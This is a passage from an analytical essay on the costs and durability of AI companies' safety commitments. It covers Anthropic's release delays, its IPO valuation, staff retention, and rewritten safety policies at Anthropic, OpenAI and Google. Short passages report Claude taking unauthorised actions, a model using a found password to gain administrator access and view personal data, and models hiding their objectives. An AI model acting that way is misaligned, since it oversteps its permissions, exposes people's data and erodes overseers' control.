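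Perrigo writes that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. NDTV reports that Amodei later called it "very commercially expensive" on a podcast and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. He thought the world had probably gained a few months in return.

Nobody can check either estimate. Anthropic had much less money than Microsoft-backed OpenAI and might have struggled to serve a sudden rush of users. But user numbers since then fit the right-hand side of the table, where customers don't come back. ChatGPT launched more than three months before Claude, and three years later it still had many times as many users. The loss may have been less serious than that gap suggests, because Anthropic built a very large business selling to companies instead.

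The delay gained the world little time because Anthropic could postpone the race only until somebody else started it. Amodei told Perrigo the decision was like a prisoner's dilemma, and it does resemble the game in which the careful company earns 2 and its fast rival earns 8. He suspected he had done the right thing, but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

Anthropic did gain a reputation among many people concerned with AI safety, who saw the decision as a sign that the company put safety above money. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studies such "costly signals", which are more believable than ordinary promises because the sender has something to lose. Holding back Claude was a strong signal because Anthropic couldn't recover the consumers it had lost. It is also hard to dismiss as a publicity stunt, because few people outside the company knew the model existed.

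### Limiting Mythos to selected partners

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, as could more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

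Mythos Preview's revenue is not public, but it was probably small compared with Anthropic's other sales. The fifty or so organisations would each have had to spend more than $2 million, on top of their free use, for it to reach even 1% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue.

Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to paying customers. If a general release in April would have added 20% to revenue, the nine-week delay cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion in revenue, the same as in the first example.

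That figure is probably too high, because Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to sell much more. *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* (Adepu) reports that OpenAI told investors this was the real reason for holding Mythos back. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter and the company was soon buying capacity at short notice. If chips were scarce, a wider release of Mythos would have left fewer of them to run Opus, so Anthropic would have gained Mythos sales but lost some Opus sales.

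Anthropic could have had both reasons, in which case it gave up less for safety than it seemed to. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point about the company's overall record in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks it sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

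### Was the limited release marketing?

Some critics thought Anthropic was using scarcity to advertise. A commentator quoted by Low (2026) agreed that Anthropic was right to take Mythos seriously, but called it clever marketing to tell people that a model was too strong for them to have, because nothing makes people want something more than withholding it.

Newport doubted the danger in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, arguing soon after the launch that there was no evidence yet that Mythos had significantly changed cybersecurity. He thought some early independent tests suggested that it might be little more than Claude Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a handful of benchmarks. He also noted that Anthropic had accidentally leaked Claude Code's source code a week before the launch, and that researchers immediately found serious flaws in it.

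The flaws that Mythos found are the best evidence against this view. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers have since fixed both. Anthropic chose these examples, but Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* indicates that specialists were worried too.

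OpenAI, which had no reason to help Anthropic's marketing, later acted on a similar concern. In August it paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the pause as perhaps the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

Scarcity can make even a dangerous model sell better. But the governments and businesses that asked for Mythos had a practical reason, since attackers might soon have similar tools. Anthropic's later decisions don't look like an attempt to keep the model scarce. It extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a later version from $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the original price. Only vetted security and life-science users can get that version.

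Publicity about Mythos may also have helped to sell Fable at twice the price of Opus. Nobody can tell from sales how much the publicity was worth, because Anthropic's revenue was already growing very fast before April. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said that the company released Fable when it did because it had more confidence in its safeguards (Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026)). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a commercial reason to stop holding the model back.

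### Both leaders slow down

For part of August 2026, OpenAI was more cautious than Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI adopted new safety practices after finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic had just said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

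The delay did not ruin Astra's prospects, and Mowshowitz thinks competition from it helped slow Anthropic's growth that quarter. This suggests a company can hold back a good model for a while and still win business customers, who can switch more easily than consumers did in 2022.

Anthropic then paused some of its training after Claude took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. A shortage of new features may have contributed to the slowdown in sales, but the pause came too late in the quarter to explain much of it.

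### The delay of November 2026

Amodei presented the measures he announced on 30 November as first steps towards voluntarily following the law he wants. They affect Anthropic's revenue at different times.

The pause in general releases affects sales soonest, because Anthropic can't sell a finished model to the public until it is satisfied with the safeguards. The delay in pretraining doesn't reduce sales at first, since the model would have needed further training and testing before its launch. The $1.6 billion loss would come later, if the launch also slipped by six weeks. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). On the same assumptions, each extra week would cost about $260 million. The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for capabilities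 research slows its work on later models, but doesn't stop it selling the new one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The gain is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's other research continues, so its researchers can use the time to improve their methods and then start a better training run.

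The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive a median of about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later.

If the pretraining delay costs $1.6 billion and gains two or three days, Anthropic is paying between $500 million and $800 million a day, which would be poor value if gaining time were the only purpose. But the two estimates may not both be true. If Anthropic's research goes so well during the delay that dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days late, its products may also improve almost on schedule, and it would then lose much less than $1.6 billion. Anthropic would pay the full cost for so little extra time only if the launch slipped by six weeks while its internal research hardly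 slowed.

The estimate also leaves out the benefits of better security and alignment, the delay's main purposes. Preventing theft of the weights could be worth far more than three days. But Anthropic has not shown that six weeks is enough to make the weights much harder to steal.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay could be "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to use its chips for the later stages of training anyway, in which case it would lose almost nothing by the delay. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. CSET calls this kind of public commitment "tying hands", because backing down would hurt the company. The transfer of more than 100 further employees from model-building teams is better evidence that Anthropic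 is giving something up, since a company that only wanted good publicity would have kept them where they were.

### What the share price can show

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when trading opened after the announcement, Nolan reports. Investors may have bought shares because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown. The rise therefore doesn't mean that investors valued the delay at 7% of the company.

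The shares had been volatile since trading began on 19 November. The prices below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), Moadel's *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). The price for 3 December is calculated from the next day's gain.

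| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 24 November, during trading | Below $83, down 9% |
| 3 December, close | About $82.79 |
| 4 December, close | $91.88, up 11% |

Much of the early fall in Anthropic's share price had little to do with the company itself. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) notes that many investors treated Anthropic's listing as a proxy for AI shares. When Anthropic fell 9% on 24 November, CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, fell 8%. A fair test of the announcement's effect would subtract the movement of other AI shares on 30 November from Anthropic's 7% rise that day.

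Even then, the cost would be too small to see in Anthropic's share price. If the company is worth around $1 trillion, $1.6 billion is 0.16% of its value, and its shares have moved by about 10% in a single day. Rivals' releases in early December can't show the cost either, because the delayed model would not have been on sale by then. The test will come in 2027, if a rival launches a better model in the weeks when Anthropic's would otherwise have been available.

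## Do employees and investors back safety commitments?

A safety-focused company depends on researchers, who can leave for a rival, and investors, who can put their money elsewhere. If safety commitments make both groups more willing to stay, the commitments could recover part of their cost even if customers ignored them.

### Why some people work for less

If a rival offers a researcher $5 million a year, and the researcher would give up $1 million of it to do work they believe in, their safety-focused employer can keep them for $4 million. Economists call the $1 million difference a compensating differential. Similarly, a company whose work troubles people has to pay them more.

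For a frontier company, the savings on pay are modest. Five hundred such researchers would save Anthropic $500 million a year, less than 1% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Keeping these researchers matters more. Launching a new model a week sooner brings in about $260 million, by the same estimate used for the six-week delay. Few people have ever trained a frontier model, so a company that loses someone who can speed up a launch by a week may not find a replacement at any salary.

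In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire such people from its rivals, offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million, according to Altman. Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic would not match individual offers and that many of his staff had turned Meta down, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

Researchers, unlike customers, can also see whether the company ran the tests it promised. If they would resign over a broken promise, the company loses staff for breaking it even when no customer finds out. But people who leave have to be free to say why. Vox reported in 2024 that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice. Anthropic then admitted that some of its own severance agreements had banned criticism, and said it would not enforce those terms.

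### Who stays and who moves

The venture capital firm SignalFire compared the laboratories in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), using data on people's careers.

| Company | Hires still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. The ratio for DeepMind was almost eleven to one.

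These numbers fit the idea that people prefer to work for a safety-focused company, but DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff without presenting itself as one. It had other ways to keep them, including contracts that stopped some British employees from joining a competitor for up to a year. The hiring ratios also favour a small, fast-growing company, because it is hiring for many jobs and has few employees who could leave.

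Shares also give employees a reason to stay, because they usually earn them over several years and lose the remainder if they leave early. Anthropic shares worth $1 million in February 2026 would have been worth somewhat less than $4 million at the public offering in November, after allowing for the new shares issued in between. SignalFire's data came before most of that rise. OpenAI's value was also climbing quickly at the time, and it still lost a third of its hires within two years, so valuable shares alone don't keep people. But OpenAI had also fired and rehired its chief executive, which may have driven people away for reasons unrelated to safety.

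All seven of Anthropic's co-founders were still there when it filed to go public, but they also had control of the company and billions of dollars in shares, so it is hard to tell whether they stayed because of its safety commitments. The offering also made many employees billionaires, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Once they can sell their shares, people who stayed mainly for the money will have less reason to remain. Anthropic's retention in 2027 will therefore be better evidence of support for its commitments than anything available now.

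### Protests over military work

Employees at other companies have tried to impose commitments that their employers didn't want. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons.

The victory didn't last. Palantir took over work on Maven, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

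When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, more than 300 employees at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI sided with Anthropic, signing a letter that asked their own leaders to refuse the same demands. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in early March, objecting that the company had announced the deal before defining the guardrails.

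OpenAI's staff probably helped persuade the company to amend the agreement, but they did not make it give up the work. An employee's threat to leave is strongest when they are hard to replace, and most people who sign such letters aren't among the few researchers every laboratory wants.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, but he resigned on 8 September and left the AI industry. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that he had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

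Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10% and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he thought the risk from current models was low. Yet Hubinger stayed at the company. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether working there reduces it.

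Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Two resignations are weak evidence of how many people leave, and a company that recruits people who fear AI should expect some of them to act on that fear. But Coxon's case does show a weakness in the argument that safety attracts talent, because Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it hire him to work on pretraining, which makes models more capable and so speeds up the race.

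Some people suspected a publicity stunt ahead of the share sale. State of AI finds that unlikely, because no bank selling a company's shares wants the company's head of alignment science to announce that it has no plan. Anthropic could hardly have silenced its staff without losing some of them. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) joked about this problem in a mock risk factor for the S-1.

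### What investors paid

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, two weeks before Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. They valued it at $965 billion in May and $1.5 trillion in November. The table compares those valuations with revenue at the time. The November revenue figure is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| Date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation per dollar of revenue |
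|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | $27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | $21 |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | $22 |

Revenue grew faster than the valuation, so revenue growth is enough to explain the higher valuation without any premium for safety. There is also no clear penalty for the Pentagon dispute. The fall in the ratio of valuation to revenue after February might include one, but investors normally pay less per dollar of revenue as a company gets bigger and they expect slower growth. Anthropic itself told investors to expect slower growth, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

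In September, bankers had discussed valuing Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. By late October, after the company had shown investors its slower third-quarter growth, some were talking about $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, Parekh writes.

Demand for the shares was still strong. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but sold 980 million at $83. Oreskovic reports that seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at that price. Including the extra shares the underwriting banks could sell, the total came to $119.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). Google's and Nvidia's purchases are poor evidence of support for safety, because both companies profit when Anthropic spends on computing.

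Investors who stayed away had ordinary financial reasons. Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, found Anthropic's valuation too high given doubts about its competitive advantages and the size of its market.

### How the shares have traded

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next day they fell in a broad retreat from AI shares (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*). *Anthropic shares fall as fears over AI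 boom dominate* (The Irish Times, 2026) connects the fall to worries about how much the industry is spending.

The share price recovered just as abruptly. Prices after 20 November come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

| Date | Share price | Compared with the offer price |
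|---|---|---|
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | 34% above |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 17% above |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | 11% below |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | 28% above |
| Early December, close | $119.68 | 44% above |

The $91.88 close that EconoTimes elsewhere dated to 4 December is almost certainly from 27 November. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, and a 15.9% rise from $91.88 gives almost exactly $106.45.

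Anthropic's market value rose by about $830 billion between the low and the early December close. Changes in its safety commitments could plausibly explain at most a small part of that increase.

### What a share price can and cannot show

A share price reflects how much money investors expect the company to make for its shareholders, adjusted for risk and for how long they have to wait. Harm to other people lowers the price only if investors expect the company to pay for it.

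A high price for Anthropic's shares doesn't mean that investors think AI is safe, because the risk of human extinction hardly affects the price. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who believed him would gain nothing by selling the shares to avoid that risk, because the money would also be worthless if humanity were destroyed.

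The price also can't show why investors bought. In this table of invented figures, three quite different opinions of Anthropic's commitments lead to the same valuation.

| What investors believe | Value without the commitments | Expected effect of the commitments | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commitments cost money, but growth makes up for it | $1.6 trillion | −$0.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
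| The commitments attract customers and staff | $1.4 trillion | +$0.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Keeping the commitments would cost $0.4 trillion, but there is only a 25% chance of that | $1.6 trillion | −$0.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

There is some support for each belief. Valuations followed revenue, and investors expressed doubts about growth, spending and competition, which favours the first. PitchBook's Rolfes told Morningstar that safety is central to Anthropic's brand, but he also told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow its releases or limit what it can earn from its best models. The third belief is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the commitments, because investors who hold it are betting that Anthropic will break them.

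An unexpected and expensive act of restraint could help show which of these beliefs investors hold. If they had expected Anthropic to give way, its shares should fall when it doesn't. The pretraining delay looked like such a test, but the encryption rumours confounded the result. If the rumours caused that day's rise in the shares, investors were rewarding a capability that could do enormous harm to people who aren't shareholders.

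Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares because the company is a public benefit corporation. Before the S-1 appeared, PitchBook treated governance as a factor in the valuation and gave it a score of 8.0, which could fall to 5.5 or rise to 8.5 once the details were known. Anthropic then priced its shares above the planned range, so any discount did not prevent a successful sale. Nobody can measure the discount without an identical company in the ordinary legal form to compare.

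### What the S-1 says about safety and profit

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic's risk factors describe safety as a threat to profit in two opposite ways.

Anthropic could lose money if its safety measures are too weak. It warns that misaligned systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Claude now writes much of the company's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage that work. Models are also getting better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". In one case of unauthorised access that it disclosed, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and looked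 at someone's personal information.

The company could also make less money because it takes safety seriously. On the cover, it tells buyers that it must "balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against its public benefit purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). At the offer price, that stake was worth at least $75 billion, almost fifty times the $1.6 billion estimated for a six-week delay. But money given to a fund doesn't necessarily make a model safer.

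The conflict between commercial success and safety is most direct in Anthropic's statements about competition. The company tells investors that its success depends on having the best models, and admits that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the core of the business plan as having AI build better AI, and reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A shareholder who accepts that claim has a financial reason to oppose any long pause.

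State of AI had predicted that lawyers would describe the danger of extinction as more familiar business risks, such as regulation and reputational damage. Anthropic did name the danger of extinction and noted that the concern exists "within our organization", but Mowshowitz found that it did so only briefly. Chakravorti thinks AI companies need a second prospectus, because a document written for investors leaves out most of the risk to everybody else.

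The warnings may still help Anthropic keep its commitments. Shareholders who buy after reading that the company may put its purpose ahead of their profits will find it harder to claim later that it misled them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

### Raising money without a product

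A laboratory can avoid some of this pressure by not selling anything. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said that their first product would be a safe superintelligence and that they would do nothing else until they had built it. They hoped that having no customers or product launches would protect their safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

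Investors put in $1 billion that September, at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in spring 2025, at $32 billion. Some investors will evidently finance a company that says it will earn nothing for years. They may have invested because of Sutskever's scientific record and a small chance of an enormous profit rather than because of safety, since the company's only planned product is the most valuable one anyone in the industry can imagine.

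The sums are small by the standards of frontier AI companies. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue, or about $5.6 billion, on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Three billion dollars would have covered seven weeks of that spending. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that such comparisons are misleading, because large companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, while he can use nearly all of his for research. Concentrating on research helps much more if the next advance comes from a new idea than if it comes from a bigger training run.

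The company had no product but still faced competition for staff. Meta tried to buy it in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, Gross left to join Meta. Sutskever also told Patel that he might release something before reaching superintelligence after all, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. Until then, investors can't judge the company by its sales, and outsiders have almost nothing to judge its safety by.

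## Do the commitments survive commercial pressure?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The promise put little revenue at risk then, because the company had been selling Claude for only six months and its models were far from the capabilities that would have required it to stop. Three years later, when Anthropic had already withdrawn the promise, a six-month halt to new models would have cost it nearly $7 billion in sales, on the same assumptions as the $1.6 billion estimate for six weeks.

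A company gets much of the benefit of a promise immediately, through goodwill, recruits and publicity, but gives something up only when the promise starts to constrain it. At that point, a company that cares only about money will keep its promise only if breaking it would cost more than keeping it. An outside authority can raise the cost of breaking it with fines, and customers or staff can raise it by leaving. Without enough of that pressure, the company will keep its promise only if the decision rests with people who don't profit from breaking it.

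AI companies usually write their own promises, judge whether they have kept them and can change the text. The table shows how three of them have changed or abandoned important promises.

| Company | Earlier promise | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Human oversight, and respect for international law and human rights |
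| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a model whose remaining risk is above "medium" | Safeguards that OpenAI may weaken if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay only if rivals are far behind or equally careful |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2024 | A fifth of its computing power at the time for research on controlling superintelligent AI | No equivalent promise |

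In the first three cases, the company rewrote the promise instead of openly breaking it. Someone who checked only whether each company followed its current policy would miss the change.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic originally wrote that its rules "implicitly" required it to temporarily stop training more powerful models if safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include this requirement. It recommends measures for the whole industry but states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

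The old promise already had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

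Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards, and it promises to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. But protecting model weights against theft by hostile states, which the old policy would have required at a later stage, is now only a recommendation.

In a post about the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained that it could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. The company also pointed to slow government action and to security standards that no company could meet alone.

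Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused while careless developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

This is Anthropic's founding argument again, and it can justify too much, because a company that believes the world is safer with it at the frontier has a reason to drop any promise that would take it away from there. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, saw a commercial motive and called the rewrite "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business".

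The timing of some changes somewhat supports her suspicion. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stronger security standard for the first time and also narrowed it, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the threats the standard was meant for didn't require that protection. According to its version history, Anthropic (2026) decided on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. If the model had been able to, the company would have had to show how it had controlled the risks of misalignment. Anthropic admitted that ruling out this capability was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

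Commercial pressure would produce this pattern, but so would honest learning, because companies often discover that a rule is unworkable only when they have to apply it. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although its policy didn't require one. In 2024 it disclosed small breaches of its own rules, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

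Since dropping the promise, Anthropic has paused some training and delayed its next pretraining run. It had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The rewrite therefore didn't prevent Anthropic from slowing down, but Anthropic would no longer be breaking a promise if it chose not to.

### Why Google and OpenAI changed theirs

Google made its promise about weapons and surveillance in 2018, after staff protests over Project Maven. When the company removed the promise, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together, including on national security.

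Google's new principles are harder to break because they are vaguer. An outsider who learned that Google was building AI for a weapon could have said it had broken the old promise, but would now have to show that Google's oversight of the project was inadequate.

OpenAI had a different reason for its change. If a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, attackers can use that model instead, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that in this situation "we may adjust our requirements". Anthropic argued similarly in June 2026 that Fable's flaw was minor because other models could do the same thing. This reasoning is weaker if the newly unguarded model is cheaper, easier to use or more capable than the one attackers already have.

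OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the exception only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what the rival has done, announces the change publicly and judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

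The framework passed a difficult test in 2026. OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, and its *Path to Astra* acknowledges that this required stronger safeguards. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing needs. But OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as Astra approached the threshold, which it had said in 2025 it expected to do. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI says the team still exists.

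OpenAI's research promise went worse. In July 2023, the company pledged that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research teams.

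OpenAI had not explained how it would calculate the 20% or how much computing power the safety team should get each year, so it could delay without ever clearly breaking its word. Because every product team wanted the same chips, the safety team had to argue for its share repeatedly.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several promises in Anthropic's new policy depend on what competitors do. These promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could produce two years' worth of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

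| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
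| Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one such competitor is careless | No delay |

The last row, which follows from the others, describes the situation that safety-focused companies worry about most.

The two-company game is a good argument for conditional promises. If company A promises to be careful whatever happens, company B earns 8 by going fast and 6 by being careful, so B goes fast and A earns 2. If A instead promises to copy whatever B does, B earns 6 by being careful and only 3 by going fast. B then has a reason to be careful, provided it believes A and each can see what the other is doing.

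But if both companies promise to be careful only when the other is, they can also both go fast without breaking their promises, so one of them has to be careful first. More competitors make this harder. If Anthropic had five competitors and each was 80% likely to have strong safeguards, independently of the others, the chance that all five did would be only 33%. Even if they all did, Anthropic would need strong evidence of it, and the company admits that in many cases it won't have enough information.

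OpenAI's exception works better when companies know little about their rivals, because it defaults to caution. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival lacks them, whereas Anthropic can carry on unless it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy also started from strong safeguards and allowed exceptions. However, it is easy to stay "more protective" than a rival with almost no safeguards.

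Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more positively. They thought Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused anyway, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, including on internal models that pose significant extra risks. They worry that a report of unacceptable risk will cause much less alarm than a pause would have.

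Their argument is strongest for long pauses, because a pause gains little time if others keep going. It is weaker for precautions that help regardless of what rivals do, such as monitoring a company's own agents so that they don't break into other people's computers. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more of these precautions without conditions. They suggest minimum staffing for safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

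### What the law can enforce

California now provides some outside enforcement. Large AI developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate documents to meet their legal obligations. When OpenAI announced its version, it said its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Regulators can therefore enforce the legal minimum, while the companies remain largely free to change the rest.

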